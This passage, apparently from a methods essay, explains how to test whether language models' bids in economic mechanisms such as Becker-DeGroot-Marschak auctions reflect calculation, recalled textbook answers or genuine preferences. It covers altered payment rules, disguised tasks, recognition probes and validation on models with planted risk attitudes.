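| 8 | 1.60 | 0 | −1.60 |

The familiar answer costs the buyer more when she pays her bid, but that version is also a textbook problem: a first-price auction against one rival whose bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The standard advice is to bid half one's value, so a model could produce the correct answer, 3, from memory. The averaging rule is less familiar, although the best bid under it, 4, is also the equilibrium bid for a buyer with a value of 6 in a first-price auction with three bidders, where the rule is to bid two thirds of one's value.

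An experimenter can avoid this coincidence by changing the weights. If the buyer pays a share w of her bid plus a share 1 − w of the price, her expected payoff from bidding b with value v is (vb − (1 + w)b²/2)/10, and her best bid is v/(1 + w). With w = 2/3, she should bid 0.6v, or 3.6 for a value of 6. The usual first-price formula for n bidders, (n − 1)/n of one's value, gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, but never 0.6.

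A buyer's attitude to risk affects her best bid under the averaging rule, although it doesn't in standard BDM with a known value. If her utility is the square root of her profit, her best bid is 36/7, or about 5.1, because she will accept a smaller profit for a better chance of getting one. But even a very risk-averse buyer should bid less than 6, because if she lowers her bid slightly from 6, she loses only purchases that would have earned her almost nothing and pays less for all the others.

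A habit of bidding a little below value, like GPT-4o's in the auctions of Zhu and colleagues, could also look like adaptation. The experimenter can catch it by adding a version in which the right bid is above the value, which a model that always bids a bit below value will get wrong. Suppose the buyer pays half the drawn price. A token worth 4 is then a good purchase at any drawn price below 8, so bidding 8 is a dominant strategy whatever the buyer's attitude to risk. Bidding 8 earns 1.6 on average, and bidding 4 earns 1.2.

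### Running the test

The prompt should state the new payment rule plainly, in the place where the usual rule would go. If the experimenter puts the change in a subordinate clause, a bid of 6 may mean only that the model overlooked it.

A model may also notice the change and take it for a mistake. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe how reasoning models override clearly stated conditions in altered mathematics problems and puzzles, and they call one form of this "input distrust". *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) addresses this problem with a condition in which each prompt begins by assuring the model that the problem contains no error and asking it to answer exactly as written. A BDM experimenter can add a similar sentence to half of the trials. If the bids move away from 6 only when the sentence is present, the model was probably correcting the prompt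 in the other trials.

Next, the experimenter has to check that the model understands the rule. She can describe a buyer who values the item at 6 and bids 6 when the drawn price is 2, then ask what the buyer pays and gains. Under the averaging rule, the buyer pays 4 and gains 2. Under standard BDM, the buyer would pay 2 and gain 4, so the reply shows which rule the model is using. A second case should have a price above the bid. She should ask these questions in a separate, new conversation, because working through payoffs might prompt a model to calculate an answer it would otherwise have recalled. Wang, Yao and colleagues reviewed 12 published papers with economic experiments on language models and found that nearly all of the experiments had no comprehension questions.

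The bidding prompt shouldn't mention a possible bid, even as an example, because it may influence the model's answer. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability problems. A wrong answer alone lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percent relative to their accuracy without a suggestion, and one with a justification written by another model lowered it by 34 percent.

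The experimenter should then vary the token's value and the wording, and ask for one bid per conversation, with the model free to give any number, because the format can affect the answers a good deal. When Wang, Yao and colleagues replaced open answers with multiple choice, two smaller models divided their points less consistently, and all four models changed their behavior in about half of the games. Putting all 25 decisions into one prompt also made the two smaller models less consistent.

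Before running the experiment, the experimenter should write down the predicted bids for each trial. Under the averaging rule, a model should bid the full value v if it recalls the truthful bid, 2v/3 if it finds the risk-neutral optimum, and v/2 if it bids as if it will pay its own bid. These predictions don't overlap even with a margin of 5 percent of v on either side. The same prompts with the standard payment rule serve as a control, since a model that bids the same amount under both rules hasn't responded to the change.

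### Reading the bids

Suppose a model answers the payoff questions correctly and still bids 6 under the averaging rule. It most likely recognized BDM and repeated the usual advice. If so, its truthful bids in the standard version, which were already weak evidence of a preference, provide none. The model could still have a preference, because an agent that wants the payoff can also follow advice that no longer applies.

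A model might also bid 6 because it was trained to be honest and treats the bid as a statement of what the token is worth. To test this, the experimenter can ask for a "cutoff" instead of a bid and explain that the number is not a statement of the token's value. If the answers move to 4, the original wording caused the bids of 6.

If the bids cluster at 4 and follow the predicted formula when the value changes, the model is not simply recalling the truthful answer. Bids should also exceed the buyer's value when the buyer pays half the price.

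Scattered bids are harder to interpret. Any bid from 3 to 5 earns at least 94 percent of the maximum under the averaging rule, so a spread over that range could come from rough calculation. Bids around 5 could reflect risk aversion or a compromise between two answers. If bids range from 1 to 9, the model probably can't solve the problem, and the experiment provides little evidence about its preferences. The average bid can't distinguish these cases, because an even split between 4s and 6s also averages 5. The experimenter needs to report how many bids fall near each predicted answer.

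With the familiar answer bid in 40 of 50 runs, the estimated rate is 80 percent. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 5.7 percentage points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 69 to 91 percent.

That calculation assumes 50 independent answers, which repeats of one prompt don't provide. In Foster's matching pennies experiment, Gemma 4 was the row player in 480 games with the middle prize, 40 for each of 12 wordings, with reasoning switched off and a base prize of $100. It chose Top in all 240 games where the prompt listed Top first and in none of the other 240. Anyone who had used only one wording would have concluded from 40 identical answers that the model always chose Top or that it never did. Foster therefore grouped the replies by wording when he estimated the uncertainty of his results.

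A standard correction puts a number on this. If each wording gets m repeats and two answers to the same wording have a correlation of ρ, then n answers are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Fifty runs made up of ten wordings with five repeats each, and a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 17 independent answers. The interval around 80 percent widens to about 61 to 99 percent. If all 50 runs use the same wording, no correction can show what would happen with another one.

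### Familiar games with new payoffs

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a careful version of this design, presenting each game in four forms. The first is the usual one, the second changes the story and labels but keeps the payoffs, and the third also shifts the numbers. The fourth changes the payoffs so that the result known from human experiments is no longer profitable. For instance, cooperation becomes the dominant strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and players in a naming game earn points for choosing different names instead of the same one.

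The altered ultimatum game gives the responder 40 points for rejecting an offer, so rejecting earns more whenever the offer is below 40. But the same model plays both roles, and if the proposer always offers half, the responder never faces an offer for which the usual answer is wrong. An overall rejection rate would not show this, so the study scores each response against the offer the responder faced. The experimenter has more control in a BDM test because she assigns the values and can make sure the predicted answers always differ.

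Other games make poor tests because the correct strategy is to choose at random. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) had six models play rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 4 for the winner and 0 for the loser when rock beats scissors, 3 and 1 for the other wins, and 2 each for a tie. The familiar strategy of playing each action a third of the time is no longer an equilibrium. Against it, rock earns (2 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 2.33, while paper earns 2 and scissors 1.67. In equilibrium, players choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. But a model that knows this may still be unable to randomize, so its choices can differ from the new equilibrium even if it isn't recalling the old one.

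Foster's game has the same difficulty, and one of its results shows how a model can seem to repeat a familiar answer when it is mostly following the listing order. In ordinary matching pennies, both players should choose each action half the time. In Foster's version, Column should play Left less often as Row's prize rises. As Column, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose the first-listed action in 95.5 percent of its replies. Because Foster balanced the listing order, the model chose Left in 47.4 and 46.9 percent of its replies at the two higher prizes, which could be mistaken for recall of the textbook answer.

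Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) removed the familiar names in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which gave perfect answers to textbook games. They then gave it random payoff tables for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and asked for both players' strategies. An answer counted as a success if neither player could gain much by deviating from it. With the best of four attempts counted for each game, the model succeeded on 34 percent of games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. In the two-action games, picking the action with the best worst-case payoff would have succeeded 72 percent of the time.

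Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success rate on two-action games from 34 to 10 percent, so such examples don't necessarily help. The strict answer format may explain part of the low score. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, produced valid output only 8 percent of the time, and Nie and colleagues do not treat its result as a test of reasoning.

Nie and colleagues also trained the small model on solved games with two and three actions. It then succeeded on every two-action game and on 61 percent of five-action games, although this training included no five-action games. Training on calculation can therefore make a model pass a test it previously failed, without giving it any reason to want the payoffs.

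GPT-OSS, a larger reasoning model, needed no such training. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on all 144 games in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4. Only a few of these games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, are famous. GPT-OSS played close to perfectly by the standards of game theory, and its play got only slightly worse as the games became more complex. The correlation between complexity and textbook play was −0.18 for GPT-OSS, −0.44 for people, and between −0.40 and −0.42 for the study's dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. Calculation is a simpler explanation than recall for good play across the whole set, although GPT-OSS may have seen many of these games in training.

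### Puzzles with the trick removed

Studies of altered puzzles offer more evidence of recall, because the answers to famous puzzles are well known. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door with no car behind it, and the contestant does better by switching to the remaining door.

Avena and colleagues wrote a version of the Monty Hall problem in which staying is better than switching. One door hides a car, one an ordinary sheep and one a sheep that a billionaire will pay a great deal to get back. The contestant wants the valuable sheep, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both remaining doors do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

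If the contestant has already picked the valuable sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary one. If she has picked the car, he reveals the ordinary one half the time. If she has picked the ordinary sheep, he can't reveal it. So once he reveals the ordinary sheep, the first case is twice as likely as the second, and staying wins with probability two thirds. Several models still recommended switching, which is a clear example of recall. Avena and colleagues don't say how many did, so the result doesn't show how common recall is.

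This problem belonged to a set of 20 with counterintuitive answers. Eight models, each tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, got 59 percent of the set right on average, compared with 96 percent of standard exercises. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the counterintuitive set, at 84 percent. Recall of familiar answers may not explain most of the mistakes, because the problems are also designed to provoke errors of intuition.

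*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) connects the errors to memory more directly. It gave nine models well-known riddles and matched versions without the trick, where a literal reading gives the right answer. The models looked for an inventive solution in 82.7 percent of trials with the original riddles and 49.7 percent with the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to literal reasoning on the large majority of altered riddles, but each of the other eight models still looked for a trick in more than a third of cases.

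The study also measured how well the models had memorized each riddle. Greater memorization was associated with 43 percent higher odds of solving the original and 24 percent lower odds of solving its altered version. Recall would produce these opposite effects, but a general lack of reasoning ability wouldn't.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants with different answers. The models had near-perfect accuracy on the classic puzzles but did much worse on the variants. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7 percent of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4 percent and GPT-4o 29.5 percent. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while the reverse happened only 3 times. More reasoning evidently helped, although these models are now old. *Recitation over Reasoning* found a similar problem in 23 models, whose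 performance often fell by more than half when school-level questions were subtly altered.

These scores count every wrong answer, including those unrelated to the classic solution. Some of the variants are also odd. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The classic answer is that the river is frozen, but the rewritten question is whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. A model might reasonably struggle with that for reasons other than memorization.

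The way researchers choose altered problems can also make recall look more common than it is. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), puzzle writers made a small edit to a famous puzzle so that the solution became trivial. If large models solved the edited puzzle, the writers tried another edit. This is a good way to find failures, but it doesn't measure how often a model would fail on edits that weren't selected for causing failures. The same problem arises if an experimenter tries several BDM variants and reports only the one where the model bids 6.

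### When the model finds the new optimum

Strong reasoning models will probably reach 4 in many trials of the averaging version, because the calculation is short. In the private-value auctions of Shah and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's bids nearly matched the textbook answers under both second-price and first-price rules, but the model could have recalled both answers. A close match under an unusual payment rule, such as one that weights the bid by two thirds, would be harder to explain by memory.

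A bid of 4 would not be evidence of preference rather than calculation, though, because a model should bid 4 whether it wants the token or treats the question as a homework problem.

Replacing the token with a jar of honey of unknown value doesn't show whether the model wants the item or is only calculating the right bid. The experimenter can no longer tell from one bid of 4 whether the model has adjusted its bid from a value of 6 or truthfully stated a value of 4. She can still test for adjustment by comparing bids for the same jar under the averaging rule and under standard BDM, in separate conversations. If bids under the averaging rule are two thirds as high, the model has adjusted to the rule. But it could have made the same calculation from a typical market price, with no interest in getting the honey.

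## Disguising the mechanism while keeping its incentives

Changing the payment rule can show that a model repeats a familiar answer after it has stopped being correct. An experimenter can also disguise the task by keeping every payoff the same but removing the signs that identify it as a known mechanism. A model's answers should differ between the transparent and disguised versions if they depend on recognizing the mechanism, and stay roughly the same if they come from calculation or a preference.

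A new description can easily change a task's incentives or difficulty as well as its appearance, so it helps to build the disguise in a fixed order.

### Building the disguised version

Before rewriting the prompt, the experimenter should write a payoff table that gives the outcome for every combination of answer and draw. Suppose she wants to measure how much of one dull task, proofreading entries in a shop's catalogue, a model would do to avoid another, sorting 40 words alphabetically. In the transparent version, the prompt describes BDM and asks for a bid, the largest number of entries the model would proofread to avoid the sorting. The experimenter then draws a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. If the bid is at least as high as that number, the model proofreads that many entries and skips the sorting. Otherwise, it sorts the words.

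| Price drawn | Bid of 4 | Bid of 6 | Bid of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Proofreads | Proofreads | Proofreads |
| 5 or 6 | Sorts | Proofreads | Proofreads |
| 7 or 8 | Sorts | Sorts | Proofreads |
| 9 or 10 | Sorts | Sorts | Sorts |

Suppose the model would rather proofread six entries than sort the words, but would rather sort the words than proofread seven. Its best bid is 6, as with the token worth 6, because a higher or lower bid would sometimes leave it with the job it ranks lower. This number depends on how the model ranks the two jobs, so a textbook can't supply it.

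Next, the experimenter removes the mechanism's name and the phrases that usually come with it, such as "bid", "willingness to pay" and "randomly drawn price". Words like "participant" and "token" should go too. They can even prevent an answer. Wang and colleagues quote a model that declined, saying it could not take part in surveys or accept tokens as payment.

She then moves the task to an ordinary setting. In this example, the prompt can say that there is a word list to sort and a catalogue to proofread, and that the model will do one of these jobs. This departs from a standard principle of experimental economics, noted by Wang and colleagues, that instructions should be context-neutral. Neutral wording keeps out attitudes that a realistic setting might bring in. But with a language model, neutral talk of tokens and random prices is one of the clearest signs of an economics experiment.

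The single bid also makes BDM recognizable, so the experimenter replaces it with ten yes-or-no questions. Each asks whether the model would proofread k entries instead of sorting the 40 words, with k ranging from 1 to 10. She explains at the start that she will pick one question at random and have the model do the job it chose there. She then asks the questions one at a time, in shuffled order, within one conversation. Showing all ten in a table could reveal the mechanism, because economists often use such tables, which they call price lists. After the last answer, she draws a question and has the model do the job it chose.

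Familiar numbers are another clue. When the payoffs are points, she can multiply them all by the same constant, as *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) does with the prisoner's dilemma. In theory, this leaves the incentives unchanged, although in practice rescaling has changed how much models cooperate. When the payoffs are real work, scaling can change the incentives even in theory. A model that would proofread six entries to avoid sorting 40 words might not proofread twelve to avoid sorting 80. She would be safer choosing unusual amounts from the start, such as 43 words and between 4 and 13 entries, and using them in both versions. The rest of this example keeps the simpler numbers because they are easier to follow.

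### Ten choices and one bid

The experimenter now has to confirm that both versions lead to the same outcomes. Suppose the model chooses proofreading in rows 1 to 6 and sorting in rows 7 to 10. If she draws row 3, it proofreads three entries, as it would after a bid of 6 and a price of 3. If she draws row 8, it sorts the words, as it would after a bid of 6 and a price of 8. A bid of b corresponds to choosing proofreading in every row up to b and sorting in every row above it. With 11 possible bids, from 0 to 10, and ten possible draws, a short program can check that the model ends up with the same job in all 110 cases.

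The ten choices are therefore BDM with ten possible prices, and they have the same dominant strategy. The answer in a row matters only if the experimenter draws that row, and then it determines which job the model does, so choosing the preferred job in each row is at least as good as any other set of answers, whichever row she draws.

The row where the model switches shows how much it values avoiding the word list. If it proofreads up to six entries but sorts the word list from seven on, it values avoiding the list at six entries or more, but less than seven. If it never switches, its value lies outside the range, and the experimenter needs larger or smaller amounts.

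Some everyday scenarios have no amounts to enumerate. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) reports that numerical payoffs made it hard to write realistic scenarios for the prisoner's dilemma. It instead breaks the game down into three key properties and makes sure each scenario has them. This is a weaker check than enumeration because it relies on someone's judgment that a story has a given property.

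Ten separate answers can also form patterns that no bid would produce, such as agreeing to proofread three entries, refusing four and agreeing to five. Only 11 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns match a bid, so a model answering at random would produce one of them about 1 percent of the time. If the model switches once from accepting to refusing as the number of entries rises, it is responding to the amounts. But it could do this with little more than the rule that less work is better, so the point at which it switches is more informative than the fact that it switches only once.

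The order of the two options can create a false value. If the prompt always lists proofreading first and the model always picks the first option, it will appear to value avoiding the word list at ten entries or more. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, swapping the order of the two actions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation in two small models, by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and 40 in Llama 3.1. The experimenter should therefore list each job first in half of the rows and reverse the order of every row in a second set of conversations.

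A forced choice can also hide indifference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 percent of the answers were one of these. "It depends" is a natural reply to a question about abstract values, and probably less common when the choice is between two dull jobs. Still, the experimenter could allow "no preference" and settle those rows with a coin flip. An indifferent model loses nothing by giving that answer, and a model with a preference does better by stating it. If the model proofreads up to four entries, has no preference from five to seven and sorts from eight on, its value is a range, so reporting it as 6 would be too precise. The transparent version would need a matching option, such as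 letting the model bid a range.

A model may have no switching point. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* gave models a fixed series of offers in the ultimatum game, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, to see where each model would start accepting. When rejecting an offer paid 40 points, three of the 12 models had no identifiable threshold. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer. An average number of rows could hide such a case here.

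### The recognition probe

The last step is to check whether the disguise works. A recognition probe tests whether the model can name the mechanism behind a task. The experimenter copies the disguised instructions into a new conversation and asks whether they match any known procedure and, if so, which one. She uses a new conversation because asking before the choices would alert the model to a hidden mechanism, and asking afterward could let the choices influence the reply. An open question is better than multiple choice, because a list of options that included BDM would give the answer away.

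The probe should include the ten questions as well as the opening instructions, because a mechanism that is hard to see in one question may become obvious after several. Running it with one, five and ten questions would show when the model starts to recognize the mechanism. The experimenter also has to decide in advance which replies count as recognition. "Price list" should count as well as "BDM", since the advice in the literature on both is to answer truthfully.

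Some models might name BDM whenever a prompt mentions a random draw. The experimenter can measure this with decoys, such as a prompt in which the model picks a job but a coin flip decides which job it does. Suppose a model names the mechanism for 30 percent of the disguised prompts and 5 percent of the decoys. If it guesses equally often in both, the share of disguised prompts it really recognizes is

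(0.30 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05),

or about 26 percent.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* included a probe like this, run in conversations separate from the games. Whether a model could name the experiment did not predict any measure of its behavior. This is mild evidence that recognition matters less than one might fear. But the result rests on only 12 models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and a model that recognizes an experiment may not know enough to act on that recognition.

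### When the disguise makes the task easier

The main problem with this design is that splitting a bid into small choices also makes the task easier. Each row only requires comparing two jobs, and older models also bid more accurately when a clock auction broke the decision into small steps. So if a model's bid implies a value of 6 and its ten choices imply a value of 4, the experimenter can't conclude that the disguise kept the model from recognizing the mechanism. The model may have misunderstood the bid but handled the simpler comparisons correctly.

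She can separate these explanations with a two-by-two design that varies whether the prompt names the mechanism and whether it asks for a single bid or ten choices. All four versions should use the same jobs, setting and numbers. The named versions add one sentence saying that economists call the procedure the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism. The unnamed versions can replace it with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how often the catalogue appears.

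The table shows three results she might get, as average values in catalogue entries. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Only the format matters | Only the full disguise matters | Two effects cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named, single bid | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Named, ten choices | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Unnamed, single bid | 5.9 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Unnamed, ten choices | 4.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

In the first column, the value falls from 6.0 for the named bid to 4.0 for the unnamed choices. The change in format caused this drop, because removing the name changes the value by 0.1 at most. An experimenter who ran only those two conditions might attribute the drop to the disguise.

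In the second column, splitting the bid lowers the value by 0.1 when the prompt names the mechanism and by 1.9 when it doesn't. A model given the name can identify the mechanism in either format, so the 0.1 reflects the effect of the easier format alone. The remaining 1.8 suggests that the single bid was enough to reveal the mechanism, and that recognition failed only when both the name and the single bid were removed. This subtraction assumes that splitting the bid makes the task easier by the same amount with and without the name.

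With the third column, an experimenter who ran only two versions would make the opposite mistake. She would find a value of 6.0 both times and conclude that neither change mattered, although removing the name lowers the value by 1.9 and splitting the bid raises it by the same amount.

The difference of 1.8 in the second column compares two differences, so it is harder to detect than a simple one. If answers within each version have standard deviation s, an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap d between two differences requires about

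n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

answers per version, twice as many as for a simple difference. With s = 2 entries and d = 1.8, this is about 39, again from varied wordings or pairs of jobs.

The experimenter can also measure the difficulty of each format directly by assigning the costs in the prompt, telling the model to treat each catalogue entry as costing it 1 point and the word list as costing 6.5 points. The right bid is then 6, and the right choices switch after row 6. A model that gets this right in all four versions understands both formats, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a gap in its home-grown values. A strong reasoning model will probably pass. For an older model that gets only the ten choices right, the single bid is a poor measure, with or without a disguise.

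### What happens when only the description changes

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) report the largest test of rewording on economic tasks. They call a model's behavior portable if its response to the payoffs stays the same when only the description changes. For each of seven standard tasks, they used a basic prompt and 40 alternative descriptions, nearly all written by ChatGPT. One version of the trust game, for example, is about funding a joint marketing campaign, and another is about opening a new branch of a company. The payoffs varied from prompt to prompt, but they worked the same way under every description. Four models answered the prompts, both directly and after reasoning step by step.

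For each model and task, Dong and colleagues fitted a regression on one set of descriptions to predict the model's choice from the payoffs alone. They then compared its predictions for a description they had left out with those of a regression fitted on that description. If the model responded only to the payoffs, the two sets of predictions should agree.

Their main measure of disagreement is the total variation distance,

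½ Σ |P(a, b) − Q(a, b)|.

Here a is the model's actual choice, b is the prediction, sorted into up to 20 bins, and P and Q are the shares of cases with each combination of a and b under the two regressions. The distance runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

| Task | Average distance | Change with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two lotteries | 0.052 | −0.048 |
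| Guessing a multiple of the group's average guess | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Games with two players and two actions | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Contributing to a shared pool | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Making an offer in the ultimatum game | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Giving money away in the dictator game | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Sending money that a partner may return | 0.525 | −0.044 |

The overall average was 0.349. Behavior was most stable in the lottery task, where the answer depends mostly on the numbers, and least stable in tasks that involve fairness or trust. Reasoning helped a lot in the two-action games but made ultimatum offers more sensitive to the description.

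The problem looks larger by these distances than by other measures. Total variation is a worst case over every way of scoring the predictions, and a small shift in a prediction can move it to another bin and count as a complete disagreement. Dong and colleagues also report ordinary prediction error. On average, the regression fitted on other descriptions had an error only about 3 percent larger than the one fitted on the description itself, and 1 percent larger when the models reasoned first. Adding a predictor for which description the model had read raised the share of variation a regression explained by 0.076 without reasoning and 0.034 with it. So the description affected the choices, but the average effect was modest by this measure.

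DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, was tested on three of the tasks. Rewording barely affected its answers, with a distance of 0.049 for both the lotteries and the two-action games. Its answers were also close to the textbook answers, and in the two-action games it picked an action that belongs to some Nash equilibrium 99.5 percent of the time. One would expect both results from a model that extracts the payoffs from any story and calculates.

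The study can't show how much the name of a game matters. Its basic prompts announce a "Standard trust-game experiment" or the like, while the rewrites describe a scenario, but Dong and colleagues do not report results for the two kinds separately. The study also has no task that turns a single bid into a series of choices. Both gaps are reasons to run the two-by-two design on the model in question.

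Disguised board games provide more direct evidence about recognition. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested nine models on tic-tac-toe in several forms. In one, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and win by being the first to hold three that add up to 15. The numbers can be arranged in a 3×3 square where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, so this is tic-tac-toe without the board. A second form adds 5 to every number, which makes the winning total 30. A third is a story about crossing a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps.

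Rada and Lisý counted how often summaries of the models' reasoning named tic-tac-toe, and how often the models made a best move in positions where some moves were worse than others. The table shows results for four of the nine models.

| Model | Named the game, numbers plus 5 | Named the game, river story | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, numbers plus 5 | Best moves, river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
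| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 71.1% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.7% | 76.4% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 25.6% | 18.9% | 95.6% | 99.1% | 70.3% |

All nine models named the game less often after Rada and Lisý made its numbers unusual by adding 5 to them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rate fell from 92.2 to 25.6 percent. The elaborate river story disguised the game less well than this simple change did on several models.

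Most models still played well when they named the game less often, so they didn't need to recognize it to find good moves. But they wrote more. GPT-5.4 produced about 800 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and about 3,600 when the game was disguised as a river story, which suggests that it translated the story into a form it could analyze. A model could do the same with a disguised BDM task with assigned values. A correct answer would then rule out simple recall of the mechanism's name, but calculation would explain the answer as well as a preference would.

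### Objections to disguised tasks

A cover story can add reasons to prefer one choice over another. In Dong and colleagues' ultimatum game, the basic prompt offers money to an anonymous participant, while the rewrites offer it to a collaborator who helped with the work. The monetary payoffs are the same, but many people would think the collaborator had earned a larger share. Some of the reported sensitivity to irrelevant wording may therefore be a reasonable response to relevant facts. The catalogue example has the same weakness, because a model might be more willing to proofread for a children's library than for a casino.

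If all four versions of the two-by-two design use the same setting, the setting alone can't explain a difference between them. The experimenter should then repeat the design in several other settings, such as sorting street names or proofreading recipes. If the switching row stays near 6, that value probably reflects the jobs themselves, but if it ranges from 2 to 9, the 6 applies only to the catalogue prompt. Repetition can't remove the effect of an attitude that every setting evokes, such as a wish to appear hardworking.

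Capable models may also see through the disguise, as Gemini 3.1 Pro usually did with tic-tac-toe. When the probe shows this, the experimenter should treat the trial as another transparent one. But recognition does less damage in the ten-row task than in a board game. Tic-tac-toe has known best moves, while the textbook advice for a row is to choose the job one prefers, which leaves open which job that is. A model that recognizes the procedure could still distort its answers, for instance by switching at the row where it thinks a sensible subject would.

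However the probe is worded, it shows only that a model can recognize the task when asked, not that it did so while choosing. A high recognition rate may therefore overstate the problem. A low rate is more reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that reasons for longer during the task might work out what it missed in the probe. To test whether recognition affects the answers, the experimenter can write 20 or 30 disguises of varying quality and compare each one's probe rate with the values it produces. If recognition matters, the disguises that models see through most often should produce values closest to those from the transparent version. Even if they do, the cause may be some other difference between those disguises and the rest.

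Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve this problem, because a model can recognize a mechanism without mentioning it. Rada and Lisý call their recognition rates lower bounds for this reason. In Zhu and colleagues' auctions, advice about the payment rule improved the models' bids but hardly appeared in their written plans. An experimenter can count a trial as recognized if the reasoning mentions BDM, but learns little about recognition if it doesn't.

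### Withholding a name and lying about outcomes

Wang and colleagues list avoiding deception among the principles of experimental economics. An experimenter can disguise a mechanism without breaking this principle if she leaves out its name and says nothing false. She tells the model which jobs are available, that she will pick one row at random, and that the model will do the job it chose in that row. The prompt then includes everything that affects what the model gets, because the mechanism's name has no effect on it.

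Telling the model that it will do the chosen job and then ending the conversation would be deceptive. It would also undermine the method, because the choices are incentive compatible only if the model expects them to count. Some experiments have had models start their chosen task and then cut them off partway. In the catalogue example, the experimenter can let the model finish, which takes little time when the longest job is ten short entries.

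The setting should be true as well, where possible. A prompt that says the model works for a garden shop is false if there is no shop. The experimenter can use real catalogue entries that need proofreading and a real list of words, and say only that she has two jobs to hand out. If the model asks whether this is an experiment, she can say yes and record the question. That reply might change the later answers, so she should analyze those conversations separately.

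## Testing a design on models with planted preferences

When the transparent and disguised versions of a task give different values, an experimenter can't tell which is closer to the truth, because she doesn't know how much the model favors one outcome over another. She can find out how well each version works by first trying both on a model with a planted preference, which is one that researchers have trained or written into the model so that they know the right answer.

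The planted preference has to lead to a different answer from the textbook one. If both lead to 50, an answer of 50 could come from the preference or from a textbook calculation. If the preference leads to 25 instead, the model's answer shows which one the elicitation measures.

### A gamble worth 25

Suppose researchers train a model to choose as if its utility were the square root of money. An even chance of 100 or nothing then has a certainty equivalent of 25. A model that treated the question as an exercise in averaging would answer 50, the gamble's expected value. Expected utility theory allows both answers, but only 25 fits the planted preference.

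The share of the distance that a report has moved towards the textbook answer is

(report − 25)/(50 − 25).

A share of 0 means the elicitation returned the planted preference, and a share of 1 means it returned the textbook answer. Suppose the model reports 45 in a transparent BDM task, which gives a share of 0.8. In a disguised version, made up of separate choices between the gamble and a sure amount, it switches to the sure amount at 28, which gives a share of 0.12. Results like these would give the experimenter good reason to trust the disguised version more.

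The transparent version should have the model sell the gamble rather than buy it, because a buyer needs money to pay with, and under square-root utility the price she will pay depends on how much she has. A seller who sets an asking price of *a* ends up with either the offer or the gamble. If all offers from 0 to 100 are equally likely, the slope of her expected utility is (5 − √*a*)/100, which is zero at *a* = 25, so her best asking price is 25. A buyer who starts with 100 would pay up to 43.75. She would then end up with either 56.25 or 156.25, and the square roots of these amounts, 7.5 and 12.5, average 10, the square root of 100. An experimenter who compared 43.75 with 25 would compute a share of 0.75 for a model that followed its planted preference perfectly.

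She should also vary the gamble. Under square-root utility, a chance p of winning X has a certainty equivalent of p²X and an expected value of pX, so an 80 percent chance of 50 has a certainty equivalent of 32 and an expected value of 40. A model that had only learned to halve the expected value would be right about the even gamble but would answer 20 here.

### Setting a risk attitude and reading it back

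In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) planted risk attitudes in a model and then estimated them from its choices. They first measured the attitudes of twelve unmodified models, none of which reasoned before answering in the main experiment. Each model chose between two investment portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, and had to answer with a single token, A or B.

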